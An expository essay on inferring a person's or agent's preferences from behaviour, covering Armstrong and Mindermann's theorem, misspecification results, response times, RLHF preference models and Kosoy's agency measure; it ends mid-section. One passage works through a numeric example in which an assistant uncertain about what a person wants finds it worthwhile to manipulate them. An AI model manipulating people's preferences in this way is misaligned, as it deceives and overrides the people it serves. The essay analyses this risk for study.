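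An observer who works with probabilities has the same problem. The probability of some behaviour given a reward function is an average over the planners the person might have, and the observer can't calculate this average without deciding how likely each planner is.

An assistant that acts for the person could therefore do a lot of harm. Its *regret* is how far its policy falls short of the best policy under the person's true reward function. Let M be the largest gap between the best and the worst policy under any reward function, and let R be a reward function with that gap. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by g under R, it falls short by M − g under −R, because reversing the rewards turns the worst policy into the best. Either g or M − g is at least M/2. Since R and −R both fit the person's behaviour, the assistant can't guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible.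 If it has to choose once between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, flipping a coin achieves this limit, with an average regret of 1 when the worst possible is 2.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for agents that see only a corrupted version of their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann presented their paper at NIPS 2018. A reviewer for the conference said that extending the theorem to preference inference took little work, and considered the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

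### The argument that simplicity cannot help

Results like this one, which computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force if we assume that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. The idea that someone gets a reward for each blunder in a long list certainly sounds more complicated than the idea that she wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and reason as follows:

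1. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can be turned into the policy by a short piece of code that applies one to the other. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it.
2. Another short piece of code turns the policy into a perfect planner with a matching reward, a perverse planner with the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards. The matching reward, for example, needs only a program that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action is the one the policy would take.
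3. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing both a planner and a reward function also takes little code, so the intended pair is about as complex as its reverse.
5. The intended pair is much more complex than the simplest pairs.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits, and building a degenerate pair from it takes 100 more. If the intended pair takes 1,010,000 bits, and the observer halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, the degenerate pair will seem 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as the intended one.

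Steps 1 to 4 hold in any programming language in which the conversions are short. Designing a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name would require already knowing that pair. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute also makes little difference. A planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other degenerate pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner has access to the reward function's code.

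Step 5 is a conjecture, and they give three reasons for it. One is that the intended pair contains a lot of information about the person's biases. In one well-known experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A planner that describes this bias must also specify how strong it is for chocolate and for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, because the perfect planner never makes a mistake and the perverse planner always makes the worst possible one.

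Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people's judgements of what is rational vary too much to be contained in the behaviour being judged. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between certain lotteries were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate goals from errors. The NIPS reviewer first objected that the paper hadn't justified the assumption behind this step, but found their reply convincing.

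### Objections to the simplicity argument

Critics have concentrated on step 5. The intended pair could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the person's behaviour. If people really have goals that they pursue imperfectly, the shortest program for a person's policy might apply a planner to a reward function. The degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, so an observer who tried the shortest explanations first would find the intended one.

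A defender can reply that the intended pair determines both how the person behaves and how biased each action is. Unless there is a simple way to calculate the biases from the behaviour, a program that gives both must be longer than one that gives only the behaviour, and nobody has found such a way. But the defender is assuming that no simple way exists, which is what the critics deny. If the shortest program for the behaviour already contains a planner and a reward function, anyone who had that program could easily calculate the biases, even if they are very hard to work out from a record of actions. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces something, so the failure to find a simple calculation is weak evidence that there isn't one.

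Even if the critics are right, simplicity may not be enough to rule out the reversed pair. The reversed pair is 1,024 times less likely than the intended one if reversing the planner and the reward function takes ten extra bits, but half as likely if it takes only one. In some languages, the reversed pair might even be shorter. An assistant that gave R and −R equal probability would have no reason to prefer one policy over another, because every policy would have an expected reward of zero.

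Another objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but a degenerate "law" could instead list everything that ever happens, whatever the initial conditions. If we can trust simplicity in physics despite such alternatives, perhaps we can also trust it when inferring preferences.

A physicist who knew the result of every possible experiment would have nothing left to predict. An observer who knew what the chess player would do in every possible position could also predict all her moves, but would still not know whether to help her win. The comparison with physics is partly right, because a list of actual events doesn't show what would have happened in other circumstances, and physicists rely partly on simplicity to work that out.

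An observer could also exclude the degenerate pairs by hand, which takes very little information, but similar pairs would take their place, such as a planner that ignores rewards in half of all states and is perfect in the other half. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't help, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible and a perfect planner is simple too. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed scoring explanations by how strongly they make the agent optimise its goal, an approach that uses the agent's program and computing power.

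The shortest program for a person's behaviour may have no part that corresponds to a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts of the program to count as goals and which as mistakes.

### Assumptions about what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't be deduced from observations. People must already rely on them when they infer each other's preferences, since the theorem applies to people too. Anyone watching the chess beginner will agree that she wants to win, although her moves don't prove it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few simple assumptions would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

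The choice of assumptions matters most when the observer can influence the person. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may be rational and want the product whenever they have seen the advertisement, or their preferences may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit the person's behaviour with and without the advertisement.

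This can give an assistant a reason to manipulate people, even if it thinks the explanation that favours manipulation is unlikely. Suppose it can either help a person get something worth 10 to them or make them want something that is very easy to provide. The second option is worth 2 by the person's original preferences and 1,000 by the new ones. If the assistant thinks there is a 1% chance that the new preferences are what the person really wants, the expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 12. This is more than 10, so the assistant will manipulate them.

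### When the model is slightly wrong

Most methods avoid the problem of unknown planners by assuming a particular planner, usually one that is perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. How wrong this assumption can safely be depends on the model.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes perfect rationality can't rely on the result if the assumption is wrong in any way. If the observer instead assumes the Boltzmann model, and the agent takes every action at least occasionally, the inferred rewards have the right optimal policies exactly when the agent takes the best action most often in every state. The agent's action probabilities don't have to follow the model's exponential formula.

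An observer may want the inferred rewards to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones. Under the Boltzmann model, the only error that leaves this ranking correct is assuming the wrong β, which changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. For an agent with an entropy bonus, the only such error is assuming the wrong weight λ.

By contrast, even a small error about the discount factor or about how actions lead to new states can be serious, as we have seen. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought that a small error would probably have a small effect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which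 means that you can infer almost nothing about one from the other. If an assistant uses a reward function close to the true one by this measure, its regret can't be large.

Any error in the discount factor, however small, can provably put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 can drive straight to its destination for a reward of 1, or make a detour through a village. If entering the village gives a reward of 900 and leaving gives −1,000, the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. It is also worth 0 if the signs of both rewards are reversed, so the agent behaves the same way in both cases. But an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 will value the detour at 10 in the first case and −10 in the second.

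By this observer's calculations, the two sets of rewards call for opposite behaviour, but the observer cannot tell them apart however long it watches the agent. As the rewards in the village grow, the distance between the two sets approaches 1, so any reward function the observer infers must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

An observer's mistakes about the environment have a similar effect. Suppose an agent walks on slippery ground, and when it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. If it always tries to go right, an observer who thinks the ground is firm will conclude that it likes moving straight right. But the agent might dislike that move, getting a reward of −1 for it and 2 for each diagonal move to the right. Trying to go right would then have an average reward of 1, the same as if all three moves had a reward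 of 1.

The observed policy may also be slightly inaccurate. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that values x at 0.02 more than y takes x 50.5% of the time, and one that values y at 0.02 more takes x 49.5% of the time. These agents have opposite preferences, but an observer would need many thousands of choices to distinguish them reliably. Assuming that the agent's rewards are large doesn't avoid this problem, because large rewards can almost cancel out, as they do in the village.

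These theorems describe the worst case, and the examples depend on rewards that happen to cancel. Restricting the possible rewards can remove the problem, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction. For instance, if the observer knows that only one step in the environment has a reward, an error in the discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. Some error in the discount factor is hard to avoid, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

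Simulations suggest that assuming the wrong model can make inference considerably worse in less contrived cases too. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared two observers of simulated agents with various biases, in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. One observer knew each agent's bias, and the other assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Some biases made the rewards harder for the first observer to infer, and others made them easier. These differences were small compared with the loss from assuming the wrong model.

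In one example, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of a grid because it can't see the one at the top. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

### When the more frequent choice is the worse one

Inference with the Boltzmann model recovers the optimal policy only if the agent takes the best action more often than any other. This condition can fail even when the agent has only two options.

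Suppose an agent's impression of how much better x is than y varies from one occasion to the next. With probability 0.6, x seems better by 1, and with probability 0.4, it seems worse by 2. The agent always takes the option that seems better at that moment, so it takes x 60% of the time. But on average, x is worse, because

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2.

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 will infer that x is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Seeing more choices will only make the observer more confident in this wrong answer.

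The observer is mistaken because the agent's errors are lopsided. The average impression is −0.2, and each impression errs from it by either 1.2 in favour of x or 1.8 in favour of y. If errors of the same size were equally likely in both directions, as the Boltzmann model implies, the agent would choose the better option most often.

The average matters because economists usually treat it as the agent's true preference and the variation around it as error. Another interpretation is that the agent's tastes change, and each choice is right when the agent makes it. Even then, someone who has to pick either x or y for the agent once and for all should pick y if the aim is the greatest average benefit.

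### What response times add

People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better than the other, and slowly when the two seem close. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer use this regularity to infer preferences without assuming a particular form of noise. They assume only that a larger difference in perceived utility leads to a faster choice.

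In the example, the agent chooses y when the difference is 2 and x when it is 1, so it chooses y faster. Suppose it takes one second to choose y and two to choose x. An observer who knows from other tasks that these times correspond to differences of 2 and 1 can calculate the average of −0.2 and correctly conclude that y is better.

If the observer doesn't know which difference goes with which time, they can use a weaker test. For each time limit, the observer calculates the share of all trials in which the agent has chosen x within the limit, and the same share for y. If the share for x is at least as large at every limit and larger at some, x is better on average than y, whatever form the noise takes.

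The test works because an agent chooses within a given time limit exactly when the difference exceeds a certain size. If x is ahead for every limit, then differences of at least any given size favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average difference is the sum of these advantages over all sizes, so it must favour x too.

The example fails this test in both directions. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, the agent has chosen y in 40% of trials and never x. With no limit, it has chosen x in 60% and y in 40%. The times show that the majority may be misleading, but they don't settle which option is better. If a one-second choice reflected a difference of 1.2 instead of 2, the average would be 0.6 − 0.48 = 0.12, and x would be better.

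If the agent had instead taken one second to choose x and two seconds to choose y, x would be ahead for every limit of at least one second, and the observer could be sure that x is better. The test can only confirm the majority choice, because the winning option must be ahead when there is no time limit. To conclude that the minority choice is better, the observer has to know more about how decision time depends on utility. The observer also has to assume that boredom, habit or distraction doesn't make the agent faster for one option than the other.

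### Learning the errors from data

Another approach is to infer the agent's errors together with its rewards. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that did this for specific human biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or discounting hyperbolically. The approach requires the observer to have thought of the right bias in advance.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planner, whatever its biases. As expected from the theorem about planners and rewards, they needed further assumptions. In one version, the network learns the planner from tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, and is then used to infer rewards in other tasks. Another version assumes that the agent is close to Boltzmann-rational,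 so the network starts as a Boltzmann-rational planner and then adapts to the agent's behaviour.

The results were mixed. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But a network that can learn to plan only approximates an exact planning algorithm, and the loss from this approximation was larger than the benefit of learning the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early draft of the paper "a promising first try".

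The version with known rewards uses evidence other than ordinary behaviour. If a teacher asks the chess beginner to win and she still loses her queen, the observer learns how she plays when she is trying to win. This rules out the reversed explanation, as long as she accepts the task and plays the same way when nobody has given her a goal.

### Teaching people to fit the model

An observer can ask people to behave more like the model instead of adapting the model to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who compared short pieces of behaviour. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training AI systems on such comparisons.

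In the experiments, a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. People might compare two paths by their *partial return*, which is the total reward along the path, or by their *regret*, which is how far the moves fall short of the best possible ones.

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. One path of three moves collects two coins but leaves the vehicle seven moves from the goal. Another path goes three moves straight towards the goal. The coin path has a partial return of −1 and the direct path −3, so the coin path is better by partial return. But the best total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. The vehicle can still achieve this after the direct path, but it can get at most −1 + 43 = 42 after the coin path. The coin path therefore has a regret of 2 and the direct path a regret of 0.

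An observer who assumes the wrong measure can get the sign of a reward wrong. If people judge by regret and follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they will choose the direct path 88% of the time. An observer who thinks they judge by partial return will conclude that each coin is worth −1 instead of 1.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the rewards so that the researchers could check the results, but hid the rewards from the learning program. They then tried to move people's judgements towards a target model by displaying each path's partial return or regret, by training people to calculate it, or by changing the wording of the question. Each intervention had a control group. Groups in the display experiment had about 40 people each, and groups in the other two experiments had 9 or 10.

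| Intervention | Target model | Did judgements move towards the target? | Did the program learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
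| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, a little | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers only tests the principle, since anyone who could calculate them would already know the rewards. Training is more practical, but it didn't always help. When people learned to judge by partial return, their judgements fitted the model better, but the program learned worse rewards from them than from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns. A better fit between people and the model doesn't guarantee a better inference, because the model may still leave too many reward functions possible.

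Training people to calculate regret in one game didn't move their judgements towards regret in another. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. The training also had less room to help, because people in the control group already judged mostly by regret. Their judgements fitted the regret model better than the trained group's fitted partial return. If this holds more widely, programs built on partial return, as most are, use the less accurate model of how people naturally compare paths.

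Changing the question is the easiest intervention. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people's judgements slightly towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making did not significantly change how well their judgements fitted regret.

The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places. They meant one question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider both the rewards along a path and how good its end position was, but it moved them significantly towards regret. A designer therefore can't assume that a question will have the intended effect without testing it.

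These interventions supply a normative assumption by agreement. If people have agreed on how to turn rewards into judgements, the observer doesn't have to discover how they do it. Because the experimenters had told everyone what to want, they could confirm that this worked. Nobody could make the same check with people's own preferences, and training might change what people want as well as how they express it.

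People may also adapt their answers to how they think the answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

Different questions can also provide different information. Someone judging by partial return would rate winning a lottery above losing it, while someone judging by regret would call buying a ticket a mistake even if it won. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement, since together they reveal more about a person's rewards than either does alone.

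## Facts about the agent's program and computing power

Besides recording the agent's choices, response times and answers, the observer may be able to read its program or find out how much it can compute, if the agent is a computer program. The no-free-lunch theorem about planners and rewards applies to an observer who knows only the policy, so facts about the program or its computing power might distinguish between explanations that fit the agent's behaviour equally well.

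### Three levels of access

An observer with *black-box* knowledge of a robot knows what it would do in every situation, but not how it decides. An observer with *white-box* knowledge also has the program and can run it one step at a time, but every name in the program has been replaced by a random string. The observer can see that module qx7 sends a number to module b2, but not what the number is for. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds the missing labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". People have a mixture of these kinds of knowledge about each other. They see what others do and also assume, for example, that a speaker who freezes on stage is afraid.

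Many programs produce the same policy, if only because a programmer can always add steps that do nothing, so an observer who knows a robot's whole policy still can't deduce its program. Even knowing the whole program doesn't settle how to label its parts. If two modules both receive observations and both feed a third, the observer can call either of them "beliefs" and the other "preferences". The observer can also say that both only pass information along and that the third module alone determines what the robot does. This last labelling is another form of the planner that ignores rewards, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because the observer doesn't have to say where one module ends and the next begins.

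A sensible division can sometimes shorten a description, though. For example, hockey teams change ends between periods. A description of a team as trying to get the puck into the opponents' net only needs a note that the net has moved, while a list of the players' movements has to be rewritten. But the division that shortens the description most may not be the one that separates preferences from everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's critics dispute this point.

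The observer can rule out many labellings of a program's parts by requiring, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs as new observations arrive. With people, the observer might add that a sudden change in preferences usually accompanies a personal crisis, or that shouting and a red face indicate anger. These are normative assumptions like those in the previous section, but applied to the parts of a program instead of to behaviour. Researchers who read the internal states of language models also need such assumptions.

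### A planner and a lookup table

An agent's program may have no part that deserves the label "preferences". Observers might calculate the agent's preferences from many parts of the program, even though the program never does so. A label in the code is weak evidence, because a programmer can make any program calculate something called "preferences" and immediately delete the result.

Two simple programs illustrate this objection. Each controls a robot in a corridor with positions 1 to 5. The planner stores a map of the corridor and a list of prizes, with 1 for position 5 and 0 for the others, and works out which move leads to the largest prize. The lookup table just lists a move for each position. The robot behaves the same way with either program, so someone with only black-box knowledge cannot tell which one it is running.

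| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move under both programs | Right | Right | Right | Right | Stay |
| Planner's move if the prize is at 2 | Right | Stay | Left | Left | Left |

If an engineer moves the prize in the planner's list from position 5 to position 2, four of the five moves change, and the robot then goes to position 2 from anywhere. No single change to the lookup table does this, because each entry affects only one move. Calling the planner's list its preferences therefore predicts what will happen when someone edits the list. A number that the program calculates and then deletes fails this test, because editing it doesn't change the robot's moves. The objection is right about the lookup table, where "it wants to reach position 5" is only an onlooker's summary of the entries, but not about the planner.

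*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The observer changes how each variable in a situation works and records which other variables start to follow different rules. If a variable's rule changes when the observer changes how some outcome works, even when that outcome has no further effects, the variable is a decision and the outcome is part of its utility. If an engineer reversed the robot's motors and corrected the planner's map, the planner would adapt and still get the robot to position 5, but the lookup table would send it to position 1.

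A goal may still explain the lookup table's contents. If the engineer made it by copying a planner's answers, and would make a new one after reversing the motors, then the engineer and the table together pass the test. An insect with fixed habits may be similar, since it might need further evolution to adapt to a world that worked differently.

White-box access can show which part of a program determines where it heads, but the observer still has to assume that the program is good at getting what it wants. Suppose the planner's list contains −1 for position 5 and 0 elsewhere, and the program sends the robot to the position with the lowest number. It could be a competent planner whose programmer recorded costs instead of prizes, or a planner that dislikes position 5 and always does the worst thing it can. Moving the −1 redirects the robot in either case, so that test can't distinguish the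 two explanations.

### How a search limit changes the conclusion

An observer who can't read a program may still know how much the program can compute. Suppose a chess program can examine 1,000 positions before each move, and each position offers about 30 legal moves. Examining each of its moves and every reply takes 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and looking one turn further takes 27,000. If the program examines every continuation to the same depth, it can look two turns ahead.

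The program now takes a pawn that its opponent has left as bait. Two turns later it is a pawn up, but several turns after that it loses its queen. If a pawn counts as 1 and a queen as 9, the capture is worth +1 to a player who looks two turns ahead and −8 to one who looks far enough ahead to see the whole trap.

| | Sees two turns ahead | Sees the whole trap |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win | Takes the pawn | Declines |
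| Wants to lose | Declines | Takes the pawn |

An observer who knows the limit on the program's foresight can conclude from the capture that the program wants to win, while one who assumed perfect foresight would conclude the opposite. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for how far ahead the trap lies. With β = 1, it gives a player who wants to win a 0.03% chance of making a move that is worse by 8, whether the trap closes in two turns or in ten.

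If the observer doesn't know how far ahead the player can see, the capture has two possible explanations. The player may want to win but see only two turns ahead, or may see everything and want to lose. A trap that closes within two turns can separate these cases, because the first player will avoid it and the second will walk into it. By setting traps of different depths, the observer can learn about the goal and the foresight at once. However, the observer still can't rule out a player who sees two turns ahead and always picks the move that looks worst for its goal, because a limit on computing restricts how far an agent can see but not how it uses what it sees.

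### Inferring goals and effort together

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a program that infers goals from failed plans. The model agent searches until it has examined a set number of situations, a budget drawn at random. It then carries out a partial plan towards the most promising situation it found, and plans again when it finishes that plan or something unexpected happens. The observing program keeps several hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does.

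In one puzzle, an agent in a maze wants the blue gem, one of three coloured gems. Doors block the way, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but then gets stuck because it didn't collect two other keys first. The program that infers the agent's goal rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door leading to it. It settles on blue when the agent uses its key on the first door in the way of the blue gem, and it can do this without assuming that the agent wanted to get stuck.

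Tan and colleagues compared the program with eight people who watched ten such episodes. Its estimates correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. The Boltzmann observer did poorly when an agent turned back after a wrong start. It treats undoing a step as a fairly likely random error, so its estimate of the goal changed little.

In larger tests, the comparison partly depended on the observer's own computing power. A Boltzmann observer has to work out the best behaviour for every possible goal in advance. It couldn't finish doing this in the gem puzzles, and three quarters of the way through an episode it identified the right gem 33% of the time, no better than guessing. Tan and colleagues' program was right 74% of the time. A Boltzmann observer that had seen the agents' routes beforehand, and so knew which calculations mattered, reached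 80%. In a much smaller taxi task, the ordinary Boltzmann observer was right 92% of the time at the same stage, compared with 67% for Tan and colleagues' program. Their program also identified the right gem in 79% of episodes with human players, although it didn't know how they planned. But it chose from lists of only three to twenty goals, and the researchers had fixed in advance how likely each budget was.

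Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, also learn agents' computing budgets from behaviour. Their motivating example is an agent that goes to an orange star when both it and a blue star are in easy view, but goes to the blue one when finding the way to the orange star takes a longer search. The route to the orange star isn't any longer than before, so no fixed rewards would make a perfect planner behave this way, but an agent that prefers orange and can't look far ahead would do so.

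In their model, an agent takes action a in state s with probability

Σ p(b)·π(a | s, R, b),

where p(b) is how often the agent uses budget b, and π is what a planner with that budget and reward function R would do. The observer looks for the R and p that make the recorded actions most likely. This would be slow if the observer had to run the planner again for every budget. Jacob and colleagues therefore use planners that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. A single run with the largest budget then passes through the answers for all the smaller ones.

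Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. This is a warning for preference inference, because the method got the rewards partly wrong even though the agents followed exactly the model it assumed.

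With human chess players, the researchers assumed that the players wanted to win and inferred only their effort. Stronger players seemed to search more, as did players with stronger opponents or more time. These results are sensible, and the method was given no information about which groups should search more. For players grouped by strength, the share of moves predicted correctly rose only slightly, from 43.8% to 44.2%. The chess results support the measure of effort, but they don't test whether the method could discover what the players wanted.

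### Scoring an explanation by the skill it requires

The models of Tan and Jacob and their colleagues assume a particular type of planner. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, has proposed a measure that does not. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she defines the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which indicates how strongly a policy seems to pursue some goal. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. An explanation of a policy π consists of a utility function U and a universal programming language M. The language stands for the agent's beliefs, because the agent considers an environment more likely the shorter its program is in M. The measure is

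g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ that have at least as much expected utility as π according to U and M.

The first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as the agent. The second is the complexity of the explanation, which consists of a goal and beliefs. If every policy that does as well as the agent by some goal takes at least 5,000 bits to describe, and the goal and beliefs together take 800, the agent's policy scores at least 5,000 − 800 = 4,200. A policy's score can't exceed its own complexity by more than a constant, because the policy is itself one of those that do as well. Kosoy also notes that changing the programming language used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant.

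To infer what an agent wants, she holds the beliefs fixed and looks for the utility functions with the highest, or nearly the highest, value of

min K(π′) − K(U).

This excludes the contrived utility function that rewards exactly the observed policy. No other policy does as well by that function, so the first term is approximately K(π). But describing the function requires describing the policy, so the second term is also approximately K(π), and the score is close to zero.

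Kosoy also considers a variant that replaces the first term with a probability. It asks how likely a random policy is to do at least as well as the agent, where simpler policies are more likely to come up, and scores an explanation as

log₂(1/probability) − complexity.

With invented numbers, and leaving the beliefs out of the complexity, four explanations of the same policy might score as follows.

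| Utility function | Chance that a random policy does as well | Complexity in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple goal | 1 in 2⁴⁰ | 12 | 28 |
| A reward for exactly this policy | About 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | About 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The opposite of the simple goal | Almost 1 | 13 | About −13 |

The simple goal scores far higher than the contrived one and all the degenerate explanations from the previous section. A reward of zero scores poorly because every policy satisfies it equally well. The opposite goal scores poorly because almost any policy would achieve it better than the agent's does. In a probabilistic version that Kosoy has presented as a best guess, each point doubles an explanation's probability, so the simple goal would be about 270 million times as likely as the contrived one.

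These scores depend heavily on how the random policies are drawn. If each policy were instead drawn by flipping a coin 1,000 times to choose between two actions, the chance of matching the agent exactly would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The contrived reward would then score 1,000 − 100 = 900, higher than the simple goal unless that goal was almost as hard to satisfy by chance. The contrived reward scores about zero only because the measure uses the same notion of simplicity for policies and for goals.

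Kosoy presents her measure as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who concluded that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. It does answer them, but it adds a normative assumption of the kind they said was necessary, which is that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. This assumption is fairly mild. The chess beginner who keeps losing her queen still counts as wanting to win, as long as she plays better than most random policies. But if someone's errors are so systematic that a random policy would usually serve them better, the measure will attribute to them the opposite of what they want.

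### The price of computing

Measuring complexity by program length ignores how long the program runs. In a world containing only chess, a short program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, although it would take far too long to be useful. Brilliant play would then be little evidence that a player wants to win, since a short program could play as well. Kosoy's full definition partly avoids this problem because it assumes beliefs so broad that no program can act on them perfectly. But when a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that some policies might pursue a goal effectively and still be simple, she agreed and said she expected this version to be only a toy model. A realistic model would count the computing resources a program uses.

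She has sketched such a measure. It is a weighted sum of the program's length, the time and memory the program needs to prepare a policy, and the time and memory the policy needs when it runs. The times enter as logarithms, so searching through every string of n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program. The exhaustive chess program has a very large total, and a player who does nearly as well on a small computer once again gets a high score for wanting to win. What an agent seems to want can therefore depend on how much weight the observer gives to computation.

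### The uniqueness conjecture

A high score would be more useful if only one goal received it. Kosoy writes that a rock has no natural utility function, so the choice of programming language may well determine which one an observer finds. She expects the choice to matter much less for policies with very high scores.

Her conjecture concerns the extreme case, an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computable environment and maximises its expected utility exactly. She conjectured that if AIXI has the same policy for two utility functions, those functions must be *locally equivalent*. This means that near every possible history, one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier and the constant may differ between regions. Histories are near each other if they share a long beginning.

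The conjecture is false as first written. Suppose the agent never presses a certain button, and we change its utility function so that every history in which it presses the button has utility 0, the lowest value allowed. The agent now has even less reason to press the button, so its behaviour stays the same. But the new function is constant over those histories and the old one may not be, so the two are not locally equivalent. An agent's behaviour is little evidence of how it ranks outcomes it never brings about.

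Kosoy suggested several repairs, such as letting utility depend only on what the agent observes, or comparing the functions only along the histories that the agent's own policy can produce. A reader then found a problem with the first repair. Suppose an agent watches a light and wants it to stay green for as many steps as possible from the start. If k is the number of green steps before the first red one, the agent's utility might be 1 − 2⁻ᵏ or 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. With suitable beliefs, the agent always takes the same actions with either function.

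| Green steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2⁻ᵏ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 − 3⁻ᵏ | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The ratio between the gaps in the two rows grows by half with every extra step, so no single multiplier can turn one function into the other near the history in which the light is always green. The difference would matter if the agent had to choose between two green steps for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of three and a 30% chance of one. It should gamble under the first function (0.76 against 0.75) but not under the second (0.87 against 0.89). But the same action is best for the agent under both functions, so its behaviour never shows how it would choose.

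The policy in this example is so simple that its score is low, but Kosoy's conjecture concerned policies with an infinite score. The example therefore doesn't rule out a version of the conjecture restricted to infinite-score policies, though the reader suspected that this version would fail for similar reasons. Kosoy says other versions might still be true.

Even a true version would be of limited use. An assistant that infers an agent's goal is usually meant to pursue it better than the agent can. Kosoy points out that the assistant can presumably infer the goal almost perfectly only in the limit where the agent already pursues it perfectly, and then an assistant with the same abilities can't do better. With a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the assistant's gains from greater skill. She therefore wants to give the assistant a different kind of advantage,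 such as a faster computer or the ability to run computations that the agent can't.

### Thoughts as actions

ADAM depends only on the agent's policy, so it gives the planner and the lookup table in the corridor the same score. Kosoy has also proposed two ways to use facts about the program.

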